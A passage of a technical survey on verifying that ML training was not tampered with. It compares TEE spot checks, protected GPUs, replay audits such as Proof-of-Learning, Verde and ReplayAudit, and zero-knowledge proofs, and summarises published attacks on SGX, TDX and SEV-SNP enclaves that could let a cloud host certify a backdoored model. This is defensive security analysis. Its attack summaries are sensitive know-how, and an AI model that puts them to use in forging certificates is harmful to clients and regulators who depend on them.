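| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.05 | 31% | 92% |
| Language tasks | 0.10 | 4.4–14.9% | 99.5% |
| Language tasks | 0.15 | 11.7–30.2% | 99.97% |

The tradeoff between speed and detection is worse for the image classifier than for the language tasks because the TEE takes about 20 times as long as the GPU to run one of the classifier's steps. Raising the rate to 0.1 would give the same 99.5% chance of detection as on the language tasks, but the cost model suggests that training would then take at least twice as long as on the GPU alone.

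The model predicts almost no slowdown for CIFAR-10 at p = 0.05, but the measured slowdown was 31%. The prediction is based on evenly spaced checks. Ge and colleagues timed only 200 steps with ten checks, and when several random checks fall close together, the GPU may have to wait even if the TEE is idle at other times. A system running near its limit therefore needs some spare capacity.

The timing tests used a fixed number of checks, but the number will vary in real runs. For one pass over the language datasets, its standard deviation is 6 to 13% of the average, so some runs will be slower than the table suggests.

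### Why private training is a favourable baseline

The percentages are relative to private training, which is often much slower than ordinary training because it computes and clips a separate gradient for each example. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, measured the difference with Opacus, a common library for private training. On an A100 GPU, the backward pass took 164 milliseconds in ordinary training and 681 in private training. Across a range of image models, ordinary training processed 2.6 to 8 times as many examples per second as private training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a sixfold slowdown for a language model with 3 billion parameters.

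A slow GPU baseline makes fixed overhead look small. Synchronization took 47 seconds for RoBERTa-base on QQP, which is 8% of the 583 seconds that the GPU needed alone. The same 47 seconds would be 24% if the GPU were three times as fast. A faster GPU would also reduce the share of steps that the enclave could check before falling behind, unless the enclave's work sped up equally. That seems unlikely, because Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to smaller batches that leave the GPU underused.

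Private training can be faster than this. Ordinary training had only about 1.2 times the throughput of the best private version that Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues tested. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) found an overhead of 4 to 9% for GPT-2 models trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices called adapters. Ge and colleagues also used LoRA for their language tasks, so clipping may have slowed their GPU less than the larger figures suggest.

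Their GPU was still slow by the standards of large-scale training. RoBERTa-large on QQP took 1.2 seconds per step for at most 32,768 tokens, or no more than about 40 TFLOPS. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a set of benchmark results for large models, lists 735 TFLOPS for an H100 training Llama 3 70B with LoRA, using 8-bit numbers and highly tuned software. With a GPU running that fast, the enclave would have much less time for each check.

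### An example with current hardware

Suppose a client fine-tunes Llama 3 70B with LoRA on eight GB300 GPUs. In NVIDIA's test, each step covers 32 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 131,072 tokens. Each GPU processes 7,481 tokens per second and runs at 2,086 TFLOPS, so a step takes 2.2 seconds and requires about 36,500 trillion operations across the eight GPUs.

The enclave runs on a recent Intel Xeon, code-named Granite Rapids, which has circuits for matrix multiplication called AMX. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that AMX raised throughput by hundreds of per cent for large batches inside an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine. *DualPace* (2026) cites a measured speed of 40 TFLOPS with AMX. At that speed, checking one step takes about 15 minutes.

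| | Eight H100s | Eight GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 6.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Time for one Xeon to check a step | 15 min | 15 min |
| Highest verification rate with one Xeon | 0.7% | 0.24% |
| Chance of catching 50 tampered steps at that rate | 29% | 11% |
| Xeons needed for p = 0.1 | 15 | 42 |

With a single Xeon and p = 0.1, training on the GB300s would take 42 times as long as without checks. The client would need 42 Xeons to keep eight GPUs busy. The Xeons would have to be in separate servers, because NVIDIA pairs the GB300 with its own Arm processors.

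The 40 TFLOPS figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but the TEE's ordinary checks in the system of Ge and colleagues use 32-bit. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) gives the theoretical peak of a Granite Rapids system as 262 TFLOPS in 16-bit and only 19.7 in 32-bit. In *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX*, Cui and Liu (2026) get close to 32-bit accuracy by combining six 16-bit products. Even at the theoretical peak, this method would reach only about 44 TFLOPS, so the 40 TFLOPS in the example is optimistic if the checks need 32-bit accuracy.

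A 32-bit check might not be enough, because the GPUs in this example train with 8-bit numbers, which produce far larger rounding differences than 32-bit numbers. The enclave would have to allow a wider tolerance or imitate the GPU's arithmetic, which takes much longer. Freivalds' check could greatly reduce the arithmetic, but it would also need a tolerance suited to 8-bit training.

Faster hardware has not closed the gap between CPUs and GPUs. On this benchmark, a GB300 is 2.8 times as fast as an H100. AMX speed has only doubled from the 20 TFLOPS that *DualPace* reports for Sapphire Rapids, an earlier Xeon generation.

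### Moving the gradients of a large model

Besides running checks, the enclave has to receive a gradient at every step, and the gradient's size depends on how many weights the client is training.

LoRA keeps the gradient small. Adapters of rank 16, a common size, on all the main matrices of Llama 3 70B contain about 207 million weights. At two bytes per weight, their gradient is 414 MB, which a fast PCIe 5.0 connection can transfer in less than 7 milliseconds at about 64 GB per second.

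If the client trains all 70 billion weights, the gradient grows to 140 GB and the transfer takes 2.2 seconds. In NVIDIA's benchmark, 32 GB300s finish an entire step of full fine-tuning in 0.85 seconds. To apply the update, the enclave would also have to read 700 GB of weights and Adam's running averages and write them back. This takes at least another two seconds at the 700 GB per second of memory bandwidth that *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* gives for Granite Rapids.

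A single enclave would therefore slow this run to less than half its normal speed even if it checked nothing. Several enclaves could each hold part of the model, but they would have to attest one another and agree on every update.

Large batches reduce the relative slowdown because the gradient stays the same size no matter how many tokens are in the batch. In a 2025 test in NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, eight GB200s trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about a million tokens per step, and each step took 4 seconds. The 16 GB gradient would add a quarter of a second, or about 6%.

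### Many GPUs

Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and they lose little speed per GPU as they grow. NVIDIA reports that training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. Checking capacity would have to grow almost fourfold to keep up.

In NVIDIA's benchmark of the same model, 256 GB300s run at about 1,650 TFLOPS each. At p = 0.1, checking their work would take more than 1,000 Xeons at 40 TFLOPS each. Checking the work of 1,024 GPUs would take more than 4,000. If attackers had to tamper with 5,000 steps instead of 70, the client could check about 0.14% of the steps, and 15 Xeons would be enough for the 256 GPUs.

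Large models usually have to be split across GPUs, but *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* explains that common software for doing this doesn't support clipping each example's gradient, as private training does. Every GPU then has to hold the full model, its gradients and the optimizer state, which together already exceed 80 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models of at most about 355 million parameters on a single GPU.

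## What happens when the enclave itself is attacked

The enclave's checks of the GPU's work are reliable only if the enclave itself is secure. An attacker who breaks into the enclave may be able to get a certificate for a backdoored model, regardless of the verification rate or clipping limit. The attack might expose the enclave's keys, corrupt its calculations or reveal which training steps it will check.

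### What each failure allows

An attack does the most damage when it exposes a key. Anyone with the enclave's signing key can produce a valid certificate for any model. An attacker with the hardware's attestation key can generate a new signing key, forge a report that a genuine GINN enclave created it, and sign the backdoored traffic-sign classifier, all without running an enclave.

A leaked attestation key also casts doubt on older certificates, because the attacker can backdate a forged certificate. A car maker that buys the classifier years later would need separate evidence, such as an entry in a public log, that the classifier's certificate existed before the leak.

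If an attacker can change what the enclave computes, the certificate is worthless even if the keys stay secret. The genuine enclave still signs it, but the attacker may have altered a comparison, erased the record of a failed check, or swapped the weights just before the enclave hashed them.

An attacker who knows which steps the enclave will check can tamper with the others. If the enclave waits until each gradient arrives to decide at random whether to check it, there is no schedule to steal. But if it generates all these decisions from a single secret seed, anyone who reads the seed can calculate every future decision. Drawing fresh random numbers from the processor at each step avoids this. The random vectors in Freivalds' check must also stay secret. Slalom reuses its vectors for many images, so a single leak would let the GPU pass off false results from then on.

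An attacker who reads the enclave's secret key might also be able to evade its gradient checks. Gradients waiting to be checked probably have to be stored outside the enclave, like GINN's snapshots, because a long queue would not fit in enclave memory. If the key that protects the snapshots also protects these gradients, the attacker could replace a stored false gradient with the correct one before the enclave checks it.

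### Attacks that need only software

Foreshadow, an attack published in August 2018, let an attacker who could run software on the machine read an enclave's memory, including the memory of the Intel enclave that signs attestation reports. This exposed the enclave's secrets, but the enclave still computed correctly.

In the Plundervolt attack, from December 2019, an attacker who controlled the operating system could lower the processor's voltage until instructions inside the enclave gave wrong results. The Xeon E3 v6 family, which GINN's test machine used, was vulnerable to both attacks.

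Intel fixed both with updates, and clients can use attestation to check whether a machine has them. Intel calls this process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the hardware and software a user has to trust. The traffic-sign company gets this protection only if it rejects machines whose attestation reports show missing updates.

Confidential virtual machines have had similar problems. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD SEV-SNP. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let a machine's administrator load altered microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Google's demonstration made AMD's random number instruction always return 4, but marked the result as invalid so that careful programs would reject it. If an enclave accepted such numbers, its random choices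 would be predictable.

Two attacks from 2026 are directly relevant to the system of Ge and colleagues, whose verifier ran on SEV-SNP. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious host use software alone to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports, which compromises everything the certificate relies on. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software read data from a protected virtual machine. It doesn't alter the calculations, but it may be enough to steal a signing key that the verifier keeps in memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) identifies the cloud host as the threat in both cases, which is also the attacker in GINN's threat model.

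Some attacks reveal only which parts of memory a program uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a host inferred sensitive data from a TDX virtual machine this way. Intel says programs can avoid the leak by following its guidance on side channels. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues obtained similar information by watching the memory addresses that a processor sent out. Careful programming can't hide the burst of activity during a spot check, but seeing it helps an attacker no more than the timing leak described earlier.

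The client's connection to the enclave is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client can verify a genuine TEE and still send its encrypted data to a different, malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The traffic-sign company would lose little, since its images are public. Its certificate should also be safe if the company takes the enclave's public key from the signed attestation report rather than from the connection.

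### Attacks on the memory bus

Data is also vulnerable as it travels between the processor and the memory modules. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, can record or alter this traffic. Researchers published three such attacks in the autumn of 2025.

WireTap, which only records memory traffic, extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's services still rated as fully trusted, SecurityWeek reported. Battering RAM uses an active device that gives the attacker read and write access to SGX memory. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it.

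Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the recording attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which let them sign reports for any SGX or TDX program. The machine's status was fully up to date, so a client that checked for missing updates would not have detected the attack. They also took a signing key from ordinary software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. A key that signs training certificates would be the same kind of target. The attacker also has to control the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an estimate that the whole attack takes three minutes.

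De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (September 2026) that an interposer can also make writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. In principle, a GINN enclave could record a failed check, lose that record and later sign the certificate because it finds no failures. The researchers also forged attestation reports on TDX. Their device runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install, but the attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

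| Attack | Access needed | TEEs affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software on the machine | Older SGX | Enclave secrets, including attestation keys |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Control of the operating system | Older SGX | Wrong results inside the enclave |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer and operating system | Server SGX | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer and operating system | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Power to read and change protected memory |
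| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer and operating system | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, software's keys on AMD |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Control of the host software | SEV-SNP | Data from inside the virtual machine |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the host software | SEV-SNP | Power to read and change memory, forged attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | Interposer and host software | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Old data in place of new, forged attestation on TDX |

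### What server SGX gave up for more memory

The small-memory SGX in GINN's test machine would have detected a dropped write. Its memory encryption engine kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and increased it with every write. The engine also stored an authentication tag computed from the data and the counter. A tree of further counters protected these counters, and its top level never left the processor chip. An attacker who restored old data, along with its old tag and counter, would cause a mismatch further up the tree.

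*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel gave up the tree for large servers. Each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 128 MB to 512 GB would have taken four more levels. The processor has to fetch parts of the tree from memory, which slows down programs that use a lot of protected data. The tree also takes up memory.

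Server SGX encrypts memory with AES-XTS and without counters, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise recurring values, and old ciphertext still decrypts correctly if someone puts it back. To keep out software attackers, Intel added a marker for memory written by SGX and a start-up test for overlapping addresses.

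Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2025) describes what remains for two current modes. The table covers those modes and the older design, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, for an attacker with physical access.

| Physical attack | Older SGX | Server, standard mode | Server, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
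| Changing memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Replaying old memory | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The cryptographic integrity mode stores a short authentication code with every 64 bytes of data, and the processor uses this code to detect altered data (Intel, 2026). But the mode has no counter to track whether data is current, so old data restored along with its original code still passes the check.

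A client therefore has to choose between replay detection and an enclave big enough for a language model. The older design detects attempts to replace current memory with an old copy, but it has room for only about 92 MB. Even the older design covers only memory in use, so state saved to disk still needs separate rollback protection.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Intel and AMD do not regard the bus attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM because the 2021 paper had already placed such attacks outside SGX's protection. Intel recommends the integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*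 (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

NVIDIA does not seem to have published its own bulletin on TEE.fail, although the attack affects its customers. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own and ran the work without any protection. They could do this because they had forged the CPU report used to verify the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

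The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents from a large cloud company and trusts the company's physical security more than its individual administrators. GINN also keeps some value, because an intruder who breaks in over the network can't install an interposer. A rogue employee might be able to, and a cloud provider that wants to plant the backdoor itself has unrestricted access to the memory slots.

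The company that Ge and colleagues consider is in an even better position to cheat, since it may own both the GPU and the TEE. It can take the server apart in private and try again if something breaks. A regulator who accepts the certificate is relying on physical protection that Intel and AMD say they do not offer.

The stolen key doesn't have to come from the machine that trains the model. If the client accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can extract a key from a second-hand server at home and use it to forge reports for a machine elsewhere. To prevent this, the client can accept reports only from processors it knows are in a secure data centre. Intel says platform owners can help by identifying the certificates of the machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding checks of this kind.

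Such a list shifts trust back to whoever runs the data centre. This doesn't help a client who distrusts that operator, but it could work well for the regulator. The company could keep its GPUs and rent the TEE from an independent cloud provider nearby. The 414 MB gradient from the earlier LoRA example would take about 33 milliseconds to cross a 100-gigabit link, which is a small delay if each training step lasts seconds.

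### Where SGX stands in 2026

New consumer processors no longer include SGX. According to the encyclopedia article *Software Guard Extensions*, Intel deprecated it in the 11th and 12th generations of Core, which also left PCs with those chips unable to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs with licensed software.

Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's Xeon 6+ server processors of 2026 still support SGX, along with TDX. But its article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* describes a move to TDX after the coming Diamond Rapids generation. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), writes that Intel will stop developing SGX but has promised security updates until the early 2030s.

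On 2 April 2025, Intel also shut down the service that verified attestation reports from early SGX machines. Clients now use a system based on ordinary certificates, which lets a data centre run its own verification service. GINN was tested on a Xeon E3, which belongs to the generation that depended on the old service, so a client probably couldn't attest that machine today. Intel expects to stop updating its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026, while Linux support continues.

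Anyone building a system like GINN now would probably choose a confidential virtual machine, which Intel has supported through TDX in every Xeon generation since the fourth. Existing programs run in such a virtual machine with few changes, whereas an SGX developer has to separate out the trusted code.

The disadvantage is that the client must trust a whole operating system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, and although any one build uses only a fraction of them, even that is too much to review as thoroughly as Myelin's 1,500-line runtime.

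*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in Kubernetes, which many clouds use to manage workloads: an administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges by using a standard command. An administrator inside GINN's virtual machine could presumably alter the checking program after attestation had measured it at start-up. ENCLAVEX measures the application separately and releases secrets only to the approved version. For a training verifier, it would be simpler to leave remote access out of the virtual machine.

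ENCLAVEX is also meant to withstand more than its hardware can. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the memory, but they rely on TDX, whose attestation Chuang and colleagues broke by probing memory.

Moving to TDX doesn't remove SGX from the chain of trust either. As Schambach and colleagues explain, an SGX enclave outside the virtual machine signs the TDX reports. This is why a single stolen key worked for both technologies. It also means Intel will need another way to sign the reports on processors without SGX.

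### Needing fewer secrets

*VERIFIABLEFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) proposes a TEE, called an "exclave", that has no secrets for software to leak. An exclave protects only the integrity of a computation, and its guarantees hold even if the operator reads everything inside. The attestation key stays in separate hardware, such as a security coprocessor, where no program can read it.

Earlier researchers proposed "transparent" SGX enclaves, whose contents the operator may read. Guo and colleagues point out that these enclaves still depend on Intel's signing enclave, which keeps the attestation key in memory that attacks such as Foreshadow can read.

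VerifiableFL uses exclaves for federated learning. Each time an exclave processes data, it produces a signed record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. The output of one step must match the input of the next, so an auditor can follow the records from the original data to the finished model. If a hospital skipped the step that removes patients' names, the records would have a gap. An ordinary attestation report would not show the omission, because it describes only the program loaded at the start.

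Only the chipmakers can make the firmware changes that the full design needs, so Guo and colleagues built a prototype on AMD SEV-SNP with a virtual security chip. They describe the prototype's guarantees as slightly weaker. It reduced training throughput by less than 12%.

An exclave should survive attacks that only read memory, such as Foreshadow and SKYFALL, because its memory contains no signing key. It can't keep a checking schedule secret, but VerifiableFL doesn't need a secret schedule because it records every step. An exclave has no defence if an attacker can corrupt the computation. The SEV-SNP prototype would also be exposed to Mior, which can change memory and forge reports.

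Exclaves do not make an untrusted GPU trustworthy, so GINN would still need its spot checks. But an exclave could perform them if GINN gave up most of its secrets:

- The hardware would sign the final hashes in an attestation report, so the program would need no signing key.
- The program would keep a hash of each snapshot in place of the secret key that protects them. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million steps take 32 MB, which would fit even in GINN's original enclave.
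- It would draw each coin toss after the gradient arrived, and each random vector for Freivalds' check after the GPU had committed to the product. The operator could read these numbers, but too late to use them.

Ge and colleagues' system could similarly do without a master seed and draw a new noise seed at each step, after receiving the gradient. Neither change would stop an attacker from corrupting the checks themselves with Plundervolt, Battering RAM, DDRop or Mior.

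## Protected GPUs, replay and cryptographic proofs as alternatives

GINN and the system of Ge and colleagues need spot checks because the GPU lies outside the protected hardware. A client could instead rent a GPU with its own protected mode, have someone repeat the training, or ask the provider for a cryptographic proof that the result is correct. These options differ in whom the client must trust, how much of the training run they cover, how much they cost and what hardware they need.

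### Putting the GPU inside the protected system

NVIDIA has offered a confidential computing mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain that the GPU can't protect a workload by itself. It needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, based on Intel TDX or AMD SEV, which holds the code and data and runs the GPU's driver. The two join up as follows:

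1. When the GPU starts, a security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before launching it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU produces an attestation report. The key that signs it derives from an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacturing.

From then on, both sides encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange. The data are in plaintext inside the GPU, because it has to compute with them. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so an attacker can't easily insert an interposer between the two, as they could with ordinary memory modules.

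The client needs evidence about both chips. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues at Manifold Labs and Intel, 2026) describes one way to provide it. Their virtual machine places the GPU's report inside the TDX report, so one signature covers both. It repeats this about every 72 minutes, each time including a fresh random number from the verifier so that the machine's owner cannot present an old report.

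With this arrangement, the traffic-sign company's attested program controls every training step. The company doesn't need random checks, a rounding tolerance or a clipping limit to guard against forged gradients, because the GPU that computes the gradients is part of the protected system.

In return, the company has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD. Most of the GPU's security firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out how it operates from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. They could not determine which of two processors on the chip produces the attestation report. They also warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can undermine the GPU's integrity. GINN's design has the same weakness on the CPU side. The TEE.fail attack showed that a forged CPU attestation report can also defeat GPU attestation.

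### Why protected training was slow on Hopper

A GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. For each transfer, the driver has to encrypt the data and copy them into a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory, from which the GPU copies and decrypts them. GINN's enclave can skip the encryption because it doesn't try to hide the images from the GPU's owner, and its checks for false gradients apply equally to gradients altered in transit.

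The delay is small if one GPU trains alone and receives only a batch of inputs at each step. It grows when several GPUs train together, because they must exchange gradients. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then pass pieces of their gradients around a ring to add them up.

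With n GPUs, each exchange takes n − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. In every round, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If a training step needs k exchanges, each GPU therefore performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. On four GPUs, this comes to 60 per step for ResNet-50, which needs five exchanges, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, which needs 142.

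Lee and colleagues found that protection made a training step on four GPUs 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger transfers reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two.

These are estimates for Hopper-style protection, because NVIDIA had not released a driver for protected training on several GPUs. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and compared it with real hardware only on a single H100, where the running times agreed to within 16%. For GPT-2 XL, they gave each GPU one example at a time, which left very little computation between exchanges. Larger batches would make the slowdown smaller.

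### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect on performance in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using eight B200s and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they compared runs on the same machine with protection on and off.

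| Training run on eight B200s | Step time without protection | With protection | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

In the same benchmark, protection slowed inference by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted communication between the GPUs, since the computation itself ran at almost full speed.

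The B200s in this benchmark still used bounce buffers to exchange data with the CPU, although Ge and colleagues associate these buffers with Hopper. Only about one CPU core at a time could encrypt data for each GPU. Transfers to the GPU reached about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. The slower transfers matter little while the model stays in GPU memory.

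The overhead of protected mode could matter a great deal when training spans several servers, because a protected GPU can't exchange data directly with a network card. Gradients have to pass through the CPUs and bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this overhead. A new standard, TDISP, would let a confidential virtual machine use GPUs and network cards directly, but their system did not support it yet.

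### Where the hybrid still makes sense

The hybrid design offers little speed advantage to a client who can rent a Blackwell server. By the earlier estimate, it would need about 42 Xeons to keep up with eight GB300s while checking only 10% of the steps. The protected B200s covered every step and took 11 to 13% longer in 16-bit training.

The hybrid is most useful for older GPUs that have no protected mode, such as the V100, A100 and RTX 4090. The H100 and H200 have one, but the figures above suggest that it adds a lot of overhead when several GPUs train together.

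However, Ge and colleagues ran their speed tests on an RTX PRO 6000, which Lee and colleagues list among the GPUs that support confidential computing. Nobody has timed the system on GPUs without that support, where it would be most useful. The A100 is one such GPU. It is slower, which would give the TEE more time for each check, so the overhead should be no worse if the rest of the machine is the same.

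A data centre with a few protected GPUs and many older ones could also combine the two designs. One protected GPU as fast as the others could recheck a tenth of the steps run by ten unprotected ones, so the CPU's speed would no longer be the bottleneck. Different GPU generations round differently, so the checks would still need a tolerance.

### Repeating the training without an enclave

Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals during the run. A verifier later repeats the intervals in which the weights changed most and accepts the run if the results come close enough to the saved states. This requires no trusted hardware, but the verifier needs the training data and a suitable GPU.

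Fang and colleagues published attacks on the scheme in 2023. *ReplayAudit* explains that one weakness is the rounding tolerance, which has no cap on the total deviation. Ge and colleagues later used such a cap. An attacker also knows that the verifier concentrates on large weight changes, and could compute those honestly and invent the small ones.

Verde needs no tolerance, because its arithmetic is reproducible bit for bit. The client gives the same training job to at least two providers, who commit to hashes of their results. If the final models match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee settles the dispute:

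1. The referee compares the providers' hashes halfway through the run. If they match, the dispute began later, and if not, it began earlier. Repeating this finds the first disputed step, which takes about 20 comparisons in a run of a million steps.
2. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation, such as a matrix product, where the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output.
3. The referee recomputes that one operation and rejects the provider who got it wrong.

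The referee does so little computation that the client could fill the role with an ordinary computer. One honest provider is enough to expose the others, even if they falsified only a single gradient, which sampling can miss. But the client pays for at least two complete training runs, and reproducible arithmetic may slow them. If all the providers collude, the client cannot detect tampering. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that an outsider cannot verify the outcome from one party's evidence. A car maker that later buys the classifier would have to trust that the two providers were independent.

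*ReplayAudit*, from November 2026, needs only one provider and an auditor. The provider records the loss and the size of the weight update at each step, then commits to all the records before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers look. About 80% of the checks go to the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest go to steps chosen at random from the other 85%. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last saved state before it, repeats the training up to that point and compares the results bit by bit.

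The ranking works well for some kinds of tampering and badly for others. In three 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the provider quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. Three of the five were in the unusual group each time, so the auditor needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step, compared with 74 if the steps were chosen at random. When the provider skipped five updates instead, none were in the unusual group in two of the runs, and the auditor would have needed 92 checks for the same chance.

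The next table shows timings for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps. Each pair of audits aims for the same 90% chance.

| Tampering the audit is meant to catch | Random checks | Checks guided by the ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate raised at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate raised at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

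In the first case, the number of checks fell by 68% but the time by only 49%, because checking one step can mean repeating several earlier ones. Calculating the number of checks also required knowing which steps the provider had tampered with, which a real auditor wouldn't know. All the timings come from audits of a single honest run, so they are little evidence of how much the savings vary from run to run.

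For the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training and record-keeping added 13 to 50% to the provider's running time, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the increase came from the deterministic arithmetic. The auditor also needs the same type of GPU as the provider and access to the model and the training data.

An auditor with such a GPU can repeat the whole run in roughly the time training took, far less than a CPU TEE would need. If the auditor has the resources for a second run, it can check every step and detect even a single false gradient. For most clients, it is unclear who this auditor would be, since a client with its own trusted GPU might have trained the model there in the first place.

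### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret values in it. The provider commits to the model's weights and the training data, then writes the training step as a long list of equations and proves that the values it computed satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds. The client has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not a chipmaker, auditor or second provider.

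Part of the method resembles Freivalds' check. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and the sumcheck protocol tests a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial that must be consistent with the previous one. A false sum almost certainly leads to a contradiction by the last round. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

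A proof takes little computation to verify but a great deal of computation and memory to produce. The prover has to process every intermediate value of the calculation, in a number system that GPUs handle much less efficiently than ordinary floating point. For a model with 7 billion parameters, according to Xia and colleagues, the prover uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total over a single fine-tuning step. An 80 GB GPU can handle this only because the program processes one layer at a time.

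*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), called VeriLoRA in later papers, proves that the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of LoRA fine-tuning were computed correctly, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table compares it with VFT, another system for LoRA; VeriDP, which proves differentially private training; and Kaizen, which proves ordinary training of a whole network. The figures come from Xia and colleagues and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

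| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step |
| VFT | Not reported | 17–31 s per step |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 s per training example |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 s per step |

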